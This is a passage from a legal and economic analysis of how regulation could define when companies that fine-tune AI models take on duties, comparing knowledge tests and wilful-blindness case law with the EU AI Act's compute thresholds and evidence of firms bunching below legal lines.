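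A €500,000 compliance programme is still a much larger burden than several hours of paperwork. To study avoidance at that scale, researchers would need records from companies that run fine-tuning services, which can see whether customers use the safety tests they offer. If one jurisdiction adopted a knowledge test, researchers could compare how customers' use of safety tests changed there and among similar customers elsewhere. The records would have to begin well before the law took effect, and researchers would also have to find out whether customers who stopped using the service's tests had started running their own privately.

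## Can the law of wilful blindness stop deliberate ignorance?

Supporters of a knowledge test reply that courts have long treated some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. If a law on modifiers did the same, a company that cancelled a safety test because it expected a bad result would have the same duties as one that ran the test and saw the bad result. The doctrine of wilful blindness probably covers that company, but it doesn't cover most modifiers who never test, because it applies only to people who already strongly suspect the truth.

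### From a hidden compartment to a deep fryer

A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered a man named Jewell $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. Jewell later told an agent he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an odd empty space but did not investigate it. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. The law punished only people who imported or possessed drugs "knowingly", and Jewell testified that he hadn't known.

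In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Jewell's conviction by nine votes to four. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of. If deliberate ignorance were a defence, many couriers could avoid conviction by truthfully testifying that they didn't know what they were carrying.

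The majority relied on the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute by the American Law Institute. Under section 2.02(7), a person knows a fact if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe that it does not exist. Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the court, dissented because the jury instruction had not mentioned either condition. He wrote that a child who carries a gift-wrapped package home from Mexico and decides not to look inside is innocent unless aware of a high probability that it contains drugs.

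The Code's drafters limited the clause to existing facts and excluded the future results of a person's conduct. Whether a finished model explains how to make nerve agents is an existing fact, but whether next week's training will make it do so is a future result. A law that copied the clause would therefore not apply to a modifier's suspicions about a model until that model existed.

The Supreme Court set out the current test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply deep fryers to an American company. In Hong Kong, where products usually carry no American patent markings, it bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's design, and he didn't find SEB's patent.

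The Court held Pentalpha liable for inducing infringement, which requires knowledge, and distinguished three states of mind:

- A wilfully blind person believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.
- A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk.
- A negligent person should have known of such a risk but didn't.

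The Supreme Court held that only wilful blindness counts as knowledge. It rejected the lower court's test, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, as too broad.

A modifier could act much as Pentalpha did by training a model on insecure code, then hiring a safety tester without mentioning the code. The tester wouldn't know to ask for answers in a code-like format, so they could miss the kind of misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found and give the model a clean report.

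### How strong the suspicion must be

Simons (2022) reviewed hundreds of recent cases for *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* and found that courts almost never define "high probability". He thinks the drafters of the Model Penal Code meant more than 50%, since they used the weaker word "substantial" for recklessness.

A threshold that high removes little of the incentive to stay ignorant. The hypothetical company in the earlier example thought there was a 10% chance that its model was risky, and it saved €40,000 by not testing. A 10% chance is not a high probability, so the doctrine does not change this company's incentive.

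Suppose the company instead thought there was a 60% chance that the model was risky. Testing would have an expected cost of €320,000, while ignorance would have an expected cost of €180,000 without the doctrine. If wilful blindness exposed the company to a 50% chance of a €1.5 million fine whenever the model was risky, the expected cost of ignorance would rise to €630,000. The doctrine therefore gives a company a reason to test only once it is already fairly sure that the model is risky.

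The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, narrows the law further by making an exception for people who actually believe the suspected fact is false. Simons finds this exception hard to justify. Two couriers might each see a 40% chance that a package contains drugs, but only one goes on to conclude that it doesn't. If 40% is enough for wilful blindness, the exception excuses that courier and not the other. It would also excuse an engineer who has talked himself into believing that his model is safe.

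### Whether a person must do something to stay ignorant

Jewell didn't look any further, but he took no active step to avoid learning the truth. Read literally, the "deliberate actions" requirement in *Global-Tech* would excuse both him and a modifier who suspects a problem and does nothing.

Judge Pierre Leval rejected that reading in a separate opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Fofanah* (2014). The Supreme Court had cited twelve opinions in saying that all the appeals courts appeared to require deliberate action to avoid learning the truth, but Leval wrote that none of the twelve did. In his view, it is enough that a person knows a fact is highly probable and consciously decides to act without confirming it. He gave the example of a courier whom a drug dealer pays $5,000 to carry a package a few blocks. The courier doesn't need to take steps to avoid learning what is inside,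 because nobody is going to tell him.

Leval's argument is persuasive for modifiers too, since a model's faults aren't always obvious and a modifier can stay ignorant of them by doing nothing. But if the modifier took no active step to avoid finding out, a court has little evidence to distinguish someone who suppressed a suspicion from someone who was never curious. The Seventh Circuit accepts in principle that avoidance can be purely mental, but Simons reports that its judges have warned that the law does not require every defendant to be inquisitive.

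### English and EU law

English courts reach a similar result by looking for a decision instead of an action. In the House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001), insurers refused to pay in full for a ship that had burned. They argued that its owners had turned a blind eye to the master's incompetence and to defective dampers, which should have helped to contain the fire. The insurers lost because nobody whose state of mind counted as the company's had suspected either problem.

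The case note *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others* quotes Lord Scott as saying that blind-eye knowledge requires a suspicion and "a decision to refrain from taking any step to confirm" it. He added that the suspicion must be firmly grounded and concern specific facts, so a modifier with only a general unease about fine-tuning would not have blind-eye knowledge.

EU law on online platforms goes further. A company that hosts other people's content is normally exempt from liability for it, but in a claim for damages it loses the exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent and did not act quickly. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), a dispute about unauthorised sales of cosmetics, the Court of Justice held that a company meets the awareness condition if it was aware of facts from which a "diligent economic operator should have identified the illegality".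 The judgment is free to read on BAILII.

WILMap's *L'Oréal SA and Others v. eBay International AG and Others*, a summary from Stanford, calls this constructive knowledge. It is limited because the company must actually be aware of the underlying facts, and the law presumes only that it drew the conclusion from them. A modifier that saw its model's refusals drop sharply could not avoid duties by declining to draw the obvious inference, but one that had seen nothing unusual could avoid them.

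The Court also held that a company can become aware through its own voluntary investigation, which gives companies a reason not to investigate. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 partly addressed this. Under Article 7, a host does not lose its exemption merely because it investigates in good faith, although it must still act on what it finds. A law on modifiers could include a similar clause, but the clause would help only if companies were better off acting on a bad result than ignoring it.

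### How specific the knowledge must be

In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the media company Viacom sued YouTube over clips that users had uploaded without permission. YouTube employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of the site's streams contained copyrighted material. The Second Circuit held that general awareness of this kind does not remove a platform's legal protection. The platform must know of particular infringing clips, or know facts that would make those infringements obvious to a reasonable person. Wilful blindness can substitute for that knowledge, but only if it concerns specific clips.

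A fine-tuning service with 5,000 customers would be in much the same position as YouTube was in *Viacom*. The service may be almost certain that some of its customers' models are dangerous but have no reason to suspect any particular one. Under the reasoning in that case, it would not count as knowing of a dangerous model.

A company with only one model has no such identification problem, but the law must still specify what the company has to know about that model. Harmless fine-tuning noticeably weakened refusals in 61% of the models that Cao and colleagues trained. An engineer who had read the study and thought her own model was typical would believe its refusals had probably weakened. She might also think there was only a 3% chance that the model posed an unacceptable risk. She would then be aware of a high probability if the legal test concerned weakened refusals, but not if it concerned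 unacceptable risk.

### Export controls as a working model

American export controls show how a regulator can adapt the doctrine for ordinary business. Some restrictions apply only if an exporter knows a product is going to a forbidden use or user. The Export Administration Regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur, so the definition covers future events, which the Model Penal Code's clause leaves out. Officials may infer that awareness from wilful avoidance of facts or from conscious disregard of known facts, so an exporter can meet the definition without taking an active step to stay ignorant.

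The Commerce Department's guidance lists "red flags", such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. An exporter that sees a red flag must inquire, and can go ahead with the sale only if it resolves the concern or the department approves the sale. If there are no red flags, the exporter can generally rely on what the customer says. The guidance also tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. A policy of avoiding bad news would usually count against the company in an enforcement case.

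This would suit modifiers better than *Global-Tech* does, because a firm can compare its situation with a published list instead of estimating probabilities. But an exporter learns about its customers in the ordinary course of a sale, whereas a modifier may learn nothing about its model's dangers unless it tests for them.

### Four modifiers

Suppose four companies fine-tune the same regulated model on chemistry data, and each resulting model explains how to make nerve agents. No company has seen its model do this. The law imposes duties on modifiers who "knew" that their model was dangerous, and courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

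**A company cancels a planned test after a worrying early result.** Before release, it notices that the model has become more willing to discuss toxic industrial chemicals, and it calls off the full test. Cancelling is a deliberate action, so this is the doctrine's best case. The suspicion may still be too weak. Suppose the company had thought there was a 10% chance of danger, and that such an early result appears in 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The chance of danger is now

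(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%

which is just under half. The company can also say that it cancelled the test to save money or meet a deadline, and courts require that the purpose was to avoid the truth. An email mentioning legal duties would probably settle the matter. A company that had never scheduled a test would leave no such evidence, so the doctrine gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against planning one.

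**A company that never thinks of testing** is not wilfully blind, however careless it is, because it suspects nothing. This may be the most common case, since most of the ignorance in Exley and Kessler's experiments was not strategic.

**A company suspects a problem but takes no active step to avoid confirming it.** Its engineer thinks the model is probably dangerous and releases it without checking. The company is wilfully blind under Leval's reading of *Global-Tech*, but not under a literal one.

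**What a company knows is spread across its teams.** The data team knows that the training set included toxicology papers. The legal team has a specific warning from the original developer on file. A support worker has read a customer's complaint about an alarming answer. Anyone who knew all three facts would strongly suspect a problem, but no one at the company knows all three.

American courts sometimes combine what a company's employees know and attribute it to the company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The First Circuit approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. The court reasoned that large organisations that divide up their work should not escape liability by dividing up information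 as well.

Critics call this "collective knowledge" a fiction because it can attribute to a company a guilty state of mind that no person in it had. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in a 1997 article that the bank case gives the doctrine little support, since the jury also had evidence of deliberate indifference. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit rejected collective knowledge as proof that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government, calling the doctrine a loose form of constructive knowledge.

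Even a court that accepted the doctrine would have trouble combining it with wilful blindness. The doctrine can combine facts known to three different employees, but if none of them suspected anything, combining what they knew does not show a decision to avoid the truth. The company would be wilfully blind if a manager had separated the teams for that purpose. Otherwise the better-resourced company would escape because its teams communicated poorly, while a ten-person firm in which one engineer had seen all three facts might not.

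| Company | *Global-Tech*, read literally | Leval's reading | Diligent operator (*L'Oréal*) | "Should have known" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels a planned test | Caught if the suspicion was strong | Caught if the suspicion was strong | Probably caught | Caught |
| Never thinks of testing | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes unless it saw suspicious facts | Caught if a competent company would have tested |
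| Suspects but does nothing | Escapes | Caught if the suspicion was strong | Caught if the suspicion rested on clear facts | Caught |
| Facts spread across teams | Escapes | Escapes | Depends on whose awareness counts | Probably caught |

### Is wilful ignorance as blameworthy as knowledge?

Several scholars dispute the courts' usual justification for the doctrine, which is that the wilfully blind are as blameworthy as those who know. Ira Robbins argued in 1990 that courts should use recklessness instead. That standard would cover a company that suspects but does nothing, provided it saw a substantial risk and ignoring that risk was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.

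David Luban, in *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), thinks the blame for deliberate ignorance depends on why a person stays ignorant. He distinguishes a fox, who arranges not to know so that he can do wrong and deny it later, from an ostrich, who can't face an unpleasant truth. The fox is at least as blameworthy as someone who knows, but an ostrich who would have stopped on learning the truth seems less so. A modifier who cancels a test on a lawyer's advice resembles the fox, while an anxious founder who keeps putting the test off resembles the ostrich.

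Alexander Sarch asks whether the person breached a duty to find out. In one of Sarch's examples, as Simons describes it, a drug maker skips a study of risks to a few patients because the delay would deprive many others of a valuable medicine. Skipping the study may be wrong, but it is nearly justified, so the company is less blameworthy than one that knows the drug will severely harm those patients. A hospital firm that released a useful tool without an expensive weapons test could make a similar argument.

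Simons accepts the doctrine in principle but would narrow or suspend it until research shows that juries can apply it consistently. He reports that appeals courts often find mistakes in jury instructions but almost never overturn the convictions.

Whether wilful blindness is as blameworthy as knowledge matters less than this debate suggests when the law is deciding who is regulated. Kennedy, dissenting again in *Global-Tech* 35 years after *Jewell*, pointed out that arguments from criminal punishment have no force in patent law, which exists to promote invention. Those arguments have no force for a duty to register a model either, but equal blame would matter if the law imposed large fines on modifiers who failed to register.

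### Three ways to extend the law

Kennedy also objected that judges should not widen the meaning of "knowledge" by analogy. A legislature can avoid that problem by writing wilful blindness into the statute. Minnesota has done so for environmental crimes, where evidence that a person "took affirmative steps to shield the person from relevant information" can establish knowledge. But this provision covers only people who take such steps, so a legislature that wants to cover more modifiers must go beyond the doctrine.

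It could adopt a constructive knowledge test, which would cover everyone who should have known. Kennedy noted in *Jewell* that courts had sometimes treated people as having knowledge when they failed in a duty to inform themselves, generally under regulatory statutes. This test would cover the company that never thought of testing, and probably the one with scattered facts. It would also give up certainty and much of the fairness that makes a knowledge test attractive, since the hospital firm could acquire duties because of a danger it had never thought of.

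A duty to inquire is narrower if it arises only from red flags, as in export control. A regulator might list a specific warning from the original developer, training data about weapons or toxic chemicals, a customer's request to remove refusals, or a sharp drop in refusals during routine checks. A modifier that saw one of these flags would have to test the model, and if it did not, it would be treated as knowing whatever the test would have revealed. This removes the need to prove that the modifier strongly suspected a problem or took active steps to avoid confirming it. But the hospital firm's discharge letters would raise none of these flags, even if training on them had badly weakened the model's refusals. The list would also need frequent revision, and it would be unfair to penalise a firm for missing a flag that only a specialist would recognise.

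The most certain option is to treat modifiers as knowing whatever a proper notice states. Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, a notice gives a host knowledge of a specific item if a diligent host could see from the notice, without detailed legal analysis, that the item is illegal. A notice to a modifier could identify the model, the prompts and the dangerous answers, so that the modifier could repeat the test. The modifier's duties would begin on a known date, and it could not avoid them by not reading the notice.

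Notice is also fair, because nobody acquires duties without a warning. However, someone else has to find the danger first, and few outsiders will examine a model that hardly anyone uses. Competitors might send weak or malicious notices, which is why the Court in *L'Oréal* would not treat an imprecise notice as conclusive. For an open-weight model, notice may also come too late, because other people may already have downloaded the weights.

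## Do firms arrange their work to stay below a fixed line?

A company can stay below a fixed line by using slightly less of whatever the law counts, much as it can avoid a knowledge test by not finding things out. For example, a modifier planning a training run that would use 35% of the original model's compute could stop at 33%. It would then be below the European Commission's one-third threshold, with a model almost as capable and risky. Economists call a cluster of cases just below a legal line "bunching" and have found it under some laws but not others.

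### When people bunch

To measure bunching, researchers count the cases at each size, fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the line, and compare the curve with the actual count just below the line. If the curve predicts 200 firms with 49 employees and there are 300, the excess is 50%.

A fixed line can have a very large effect on behaviour. The US government lends money to households after disasters, and borrowers must offer their home as collateral if the loan exceeds a set amount. When that amount was $25,000, a third of borrowers took exactly $25,000, although the programme lent up to $240,000. *The Cost of Consumer Collateral* (Collier, Ellis and Keys, 2023) estimates that the median borrower would give up 40% of the loan to avoid posting collateral. Families may be unusually reluctant to risk their homes, so we can't infer from this how a company would behave.

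Firms also cluster just below fixed lines. Many French labour laws start to apply at 50 employees, and the number of firms drops sharply at that size. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen estimated in 2016 that these laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. But Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier found in 2010 that the drop was much sharper in firms' tax returns than in payroll data, which suggests that some of the firms just below the line had 50 or more employees and declared fewer.

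In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to have an outside auditor check their financial controls, but generally exempts those with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu found more companies than expected just below this limit and several similar ones. From this, they estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median listed company about 4% of its market value.

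Other studies have found little clustering at such lines. In 2014, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Benjamin Olken found no economically meaningful clustering at size limits in Indian, Indonesian and Mexican law that economists had often blamed for keeping firms small. Emmanuel Saez found in 2010 that American taxpayers clustered at only a few of the incomes where their tax rate changed. The clearest cluster, at one of the income thresholds in a tax credit for low earners, consisted of self-employed people, who have more control than employees over the income they report.

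Bunching therefore seems most likely where crossing the line is expensive, many people are close to it, and they control the figure that the law counts. Most people who modify models are far below the one-third threshold, so they don't meet the second condition. The hospital firm would have no reason to shrink its training run even if a provider's duties were ruinous.

### Flood damage and the 50% line

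Unlike these laws, American flood regulation covers the modification of something that already exists. If repairing or improving a building in a flood zone would cost at least half of its market value, the owner must bring the whole building up to current standards, which often means raising it above flood level. Owners who stay below 50% can rebuild as before.

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, New Orleans gave about 56,000 homes a damage rating above 50%. About 6,400 owners appealed, and the city lowered the overwhelming majority of their ratings to below 50%. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the city had no documents to support about 95% of the changes and had not visited the homes (Skinner 2006, *Review of Hurricane Katrina Activities*).

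The first ratings were unreliable, so what looks like large-scale avoidance may partly be the correction of errors. Contractors spent six to eight minutes on each house and usually stayed outside. Their guide sheet gave a single-storey house 51% by default if the water had been two to seven feet deep, which put many homes one point above the line. When Skinner had the city reinspect ten homes with very high original ratings, eight were below 50%. The other two had received the appeal ratings closest to the line, at 49.69% and 47.68%. Ten homes are too few to prove much, and the report does not show how many of the 6,400 ended up just under 50%.

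Owners can also get below the line by getting a higher estimate of what their building was worth before the damage. After the 2024 hurricanes, Pinellas County in Florida let owners ask for one. Many got it, and their homes no longer counted as substantially damaged. Repairs of $120,000 are 55% of a building worth $220,000 but only 48% of one worth $250,000. The higher values may well be correct, since owners had to send photographs of the interior. The one-third threshold is also a fraction, so a modifier who has to estimate the original model's compute can fall below it by choosing a high estimate.

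Another gap in the federal flood rule is that it counts each repair separately, so an owner can repeatedly do work worth 40% of a building's value without triggering it. Local governments can close this gap by adding up repairs over several years. Adler and Scata (2019), in *Breaking the Cycle of “Flood-Rebuild-Repeat”*, found that 399 of the 1,444 communities in a federal scheme that rewards stricter flood protection did this over at least five years, and most of the 399 did it over at least ten. Past repairs are hard to track, especially when a house changes hands, so Adler and Scata suggest requiring sellers to disclose them.

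Adding up is also unpopular with owners who want to rebuild. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to emergencies* (2025) bars local governments in the federal flood insurance programme from adding up. According to Singer (2025), who lobbies for cities, the governor signed the act in June 2025 over their strong opposition.

### Power plants and routine maintenance

The Clean Air Act allows a comparison between a standard and a numerical threshold. In the 1970s Congress required new power plants to install expensive pollution controls but exempted existing plants, which it expected to close eventually. A plant lost its exemption if its owner made "any physical change" that increased emissions. EPA then excluded "routine" maintenance, repair and replacement, and decided case by case what was routine.

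Owners worked around that standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air* (2003) reports that utilities spread out the rebuilding of old plants to try to fit it into their routine maintenance schedules. Firms can therefore split up work to avoid a standard as well as a numerical threshold. EPA also had a numerical test, which applied when replacement parts cost more than half as much as a new facility. Most of the rebuilding cost far less, so the test constrained almost no one. The same may be true of the one-third threshold today.

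In 2003 EPA tried to replace much of the case-by-case judgement with a fixed threshold. An owner could swap components for equivalent ones without review if the new ones cost no more than 20% of the whole unit's replacement value (*Appeals Court Rejects Administration's New Source Review Changes*, Environmental Protection, 2006). An owner could have replaced most of a unit in a few stages unless EPA treated successive projects as one.

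There is no evidence of how owners would have used the 20% line, because a federal appeals court suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down in March 2006, according to the Louisiana Law Blog. The court held that the phrase "any physical change" in the statute did not allow EPA to create so broad an exemption. An agency that adds a number to a law written as a standard risks having a court strike that number down. The Commission faces this risk because its one-third threshold does not appear in the AI Act.

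There is better evidence on how plants behaved under the standard. EPA rarely enforced it until the late 1990s, when it signalled a change of policy and then sued the owners of 46 plants. *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007) estimated each plant's chance of being named in the lawsuits from its past emissions, its investments and the size of its owner. Just before the suits, emissions had fallen by about 10% more at plants whose chance was one standard deviation higher. The plants named in the suits went on to cut emissions by 18% on average.

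The owners tried to avoid enforcement by polluting less. This is an advantage of an uncertain standard. A company that doesn't know where the line is can't plan to stop just below it, so it has a reason to keep reducing the harm.

The standard also discouraged useful work. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that stricter enforcement reduced capital spending at older plants. An early version of the paper found no discernible effect on operating costs or fuel efficiency, so the lost investment may not have mattered much. Outside the power industry, a study cited by Keohane and colleagues found that the same rules led factories to modify their equipment less often.

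### What the Commission's compute count leaves out

A modifier near a compute threshold needs to know which operations count. The European Commission uses two definitions. For a systemic-risk model, or to decide whether a model is one, a provider adds up the "cumulative" compute that contributed to the model's abilities. For other general-purpose models, only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights counts. The cumulative total treats different kinds of work as follows:

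| Use of compute | Counted in the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Training that updates the weights | Yes |
| Training of existing weights that the developer builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded examples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers in reinforcement learning | No |
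| Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking the model to find weaknesses) | No |
| Experiments that only taught the engineers something | No |

Suppose a company distils a model with 32 billion weights. The parent model, which uses 40 billion weights for each token, writes 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, and the company trains on the best tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, so the solutions cost

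2 × (40 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 8 × 10^21 FLOP

and the training costs

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP

The cumulative total is about 10^22. If the company had downloaded the same 10 billion tokens from a public dataset, the total would be 1.9 × 10^21, a fifth as much, though the model would be identical. Neither total counts the compute used to train the parent model, which might have been 5 × 10^24.

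Some of these exclusions are sensible. The Commission notes that synthetic data on the public internet may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Excluding evaluations lets a modifier test its model as much as it likes without moving closer to the line. But the exclusion for parent models leaves out most of the compute used in distillation, one of the cheapest ways to make a small model much more capable. The scope of the exclusion for public synthetic data is also uncertain, because the text does not distinguish between data a company found and data it generated and published itself.

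Safety training counts toward the threshold because it updates the weights. A modifier just below the threshold that finds its model's refusals have weakened would move closer to it by training the model to restore them. Few modifiers are in that position, but the rule discourages those few from making a useful repair, much as an earlier rule led power plant owners to put off useful investment.

The 30% error margin makes bunching hard to detect. The systemic-risk line is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. If many reported figures were just below the line, a regulator could not tell from the figures alone whether developers had trained less or estimated low. French officials have the same difficulty with firms that declare 49 employees, which may have hired less or reported too few.

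### Splitting the work

A company cannot avoid the threshold simply by hiring several contractors. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who has a model developed on their behalf and puts it on the market is the provider, and in a consortium the provider is usually the coordinator. The position is less clear for separate firms that modify a model one after another. If each adds just under a third of the compute in the version it received, the total after four firms is

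(4/3)^4 ≈ 3.2 times the original compute

and none of them has crossed the line. Measuring every contribution against the first model instead would catch all but the first firm, since the later contributions come to about 44%, 59% and 79% of the original compute. But if each firm added just under a third of the first model's compute, all four would still escape, and the total would be about 2.3 times the original. Only a rule that added the contributions together would catch them, with the same drawback as under a change test, that later firms answer partly for other people's work.

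One firm can also divide its work over time, perhaps because it releases an improved version every few months. The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification", but their section on modifiers does not specify whether successive rounds by the same firm count as one modification.

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, an earlier draft published in April 2025, dealt with one version of this problem. It had a separate condition for a modification that first pushed a model past 10^25 FLOP. The modifier would have taken on the duties for systemic-risk models, however little of that compute it had added, if it knew or could reasonably have been expected to know the original compute. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the systemic risks, because the original developer had no duty to. Hacker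 and Holweg welcomed the condition because it stopped companies from escaping those duties by dividing development among several actors.

The final section on modifiers does not contain this condition. The resulting gap is narrower than it looks. If the original model used C operations, a modifier can reach 10^25 without adding more than a third only if

C + C/3 ≥ 10^25, so C ≥ 7.5 × 10^24

For example, a modifier that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 but has added only 22%, which is below the indicative one-third threshold for becoming a provider. The Commission could still argue that the model's systemic risk had changed significantly, which is the underlying test, but the firm would have no number to go by. If the original model was trained with less than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, anyone who takes it past 10^25 also crosses the one-third threshold,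 and the general rules on cumulative compute then apply.

### Have AI companies adjusted to a threshold?

At least one firm has designed hardware to stay below a fixed line. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded certain limits, including a data-transfer speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip that transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second, and later a similar version of the faster H100. DeepSeek trained V3 on the modified H100. In October 2023 the Commerce Department rewrote the limits to cover both modified chips, and Nvidia designed another chip to stay within the new limits.

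Adjustment is much harder to detect in training runs, because few developers publish their compute and outside estimates are rarely precise enough to distinguish a run at 95% of a threshold from one at 105%. Cursor's published figures are about nine times the one-third threshold and give no sign that it reduced compute to stay below the line.

Firms are probably more likely to stay below a line on purpose when crossing it costs more. A modifier that reached the threshold for the 70-billion-weight model would have spent about $3.6 million on computing, at $2.50 per chip-hour. Documenting its changes should cost far less, so it has little reason to make a worse model to avoid the work. The duties for systemic-risk models are much heavier, so a company close to 10^25 FLOP has more to gain by staying below that line.

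### Anti-avoidance rules

Supporters of quantity tests reply that a legislature can close these gaps. It could add up all of a firm's modifications to one model over two years, treat linked companies as one, and restore the condition in the AI Office's draft. It could also include a general clause, as many tax laws do, that disregards any arrangement whose main purpose is to stay below the threshold.

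Each of these brings back some of the uncertainty that a numerical threshold was supposed to remove. Someone has to decide which companies are linked and whether two training runs are parts of one project. The draft condition depended on what a modifier could reasonably be expected to know. A clause about purpose requires a regulator to investigate why a firm stopped at 33%, and supporters of a numerical threshold wanted to avoid inquiries into intent.

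The tax scholar David Weisbach accepted in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that anti-abuse clauses make rules more like standards, but he considered this an improvement. A simple rule that produces the wrong result for a transaction does little harm while that transaction is rare. Once taxpayers discover that the result saves them money, they arrange their affairs to get it, and the transaction becomes common. The legislature then adds another rule, which creates new gaps. A general anti-abuse clause can break this cycle and keep the rules simple.

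The same could happen with the list of exclusions from the compute count. If distillation became a common way to stay below a threshold, the Commission could try to define how much of a parent model's compute to attribute to each model distilled from it, or it could keep the simple exclusion and deny it to companies that abused it. The second option seems easier to maintain. An anti-abuse clause would also cause less uncertainty than critics suggest, because it would matter only to firms near the line. The hospital firm, for example, would not need legal advice to know that its training run was not abusive.

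### What each kind of avoidance leaves behind

A firm that trims or divides its training still generates invoices, hardware logs and datasets, and others hold some of these records. Before EPA sued power plants, it asked boiler manufacturers about coal-fired units built since 1930 and changes in the units' operation since 1978, according to a trade report that Keohane and colleagues quote. The suits cited modifications made as early as 1979. A regulator could similarly ask cloud companies years later how much computing power a modifier had rented, and add up the training runs.

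A firm that never tests its model leaves no test result to find. A regulator that still has a copy can test the model later, but that shows only what the model does, not what the firm suspected when releasing it. Regulators can therefore discover and correct avoidance of a quantity test more easily than avoidance of a knowledge test, but only if someone keeps the records, and New Orleans kept almost none. The Commission expects providers to document how they estimated their compute, but a modifier that concludes it is below the threshold is not a provider, and the guidelines do not clearly require it to keep the calculation.

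## Triggers that combine a number, a knowledge test and a duty to test

A firm can stay below the one-third threshold by stopping training at 33% of the original compute, and it may stay outside a knowledge test by never testing its model. A law that uses both tests lets fewer firms avoid regulation, but how many it covers depends on whether a modifier must meet both tests or only one.

The figures below are invented. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 modified models are dangerous and that the two tests make their mistakes independently.

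| The law covers a modifier who | Dangerous models covered (of 100) | Harmless models covered (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the number | 5 | 99 |
| Had reason to know of a danger | 50 | 396 |
| Meets either test | About 53 | 491 |
| Meets both tests | About 3 | About 4 |

Nearly everyone is exempt if a modifier must meet both the numerical threshold and the knowledge test to be regulated, while accepting either one covers about half of the dangerous models but also almost 500 harmless ones. Most combined designs therefore accept either test and then try to give harmless modifiers an easy way to become exempt.

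### A number that either side can rebut

A law can presume that a modifier has duties if the modification exceeds a certain number, unless the modifier proves otherwise. Below that number, it can presume that the modifier has no duties unless the regulator proves that the modification was dangerous. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the one-third threshold in much this way. Whether a change is significant depends on the case, but the Commission will generally presume that a change above one third is significant.

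A wrong number does less damage in a presumption than in a fixed rule, and it is easy to get the number wrong. In April 2025 the AI Office proposed presuming that a model above 10^22 FLOP was general-purpose. Three months later the final guidelines used 10^23, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

The weak point is the cost of evidence. A modifier gains by contesting the presumption only if

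E < s × C

where E is the cost of the evidence, s the chance that it succeeds, and C the cost of the duties. If the duties cost €500,000 and the chance is 70%, a company can sensibly spend up to €350,000 on evidence. If the duties are a few documents costing €10,000, it should spend no more than €7,000, which may not pay for much testing. The presumption then works like a fixed rule. The regulator has a similar problem below the number, where it would have to build a case against one modifier among tens of thousands.

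### A safe harbour with an exception for knowledge

Under a safe harbour, the law does not apply to anyone who meets a stated condition. Here, a modifier qualifies by staying below a set number, unless they knew of a danger. This gives the hospital firm certainty without protecting someone who deliberately trains a model to give weapons advice.

But nearly all modifiers are below one third, so for them this is a pure knowledge test. A company can lose the safe harbour by testing its model and finding a bad result. The legislature could fix much of this by letting a company keep the safe harbour if it repairs the model before release. As the earlier example showed, a cheap enough repair makes testing worthwhile even under a knowledge test. This change would not help when the danger comes from an ability the company wanted to add, since removing that ability would defeat the purpose of the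 training.

### A basic test that decides the rest

The law could set a low numerical threshold that triggers only a duty to run a basic safety test, with further duties for modifiers whose models fail. Modifiers would then gain no advantage from staying ignorant of their models' risks, provided that the law treats a skipped test as a failed one.

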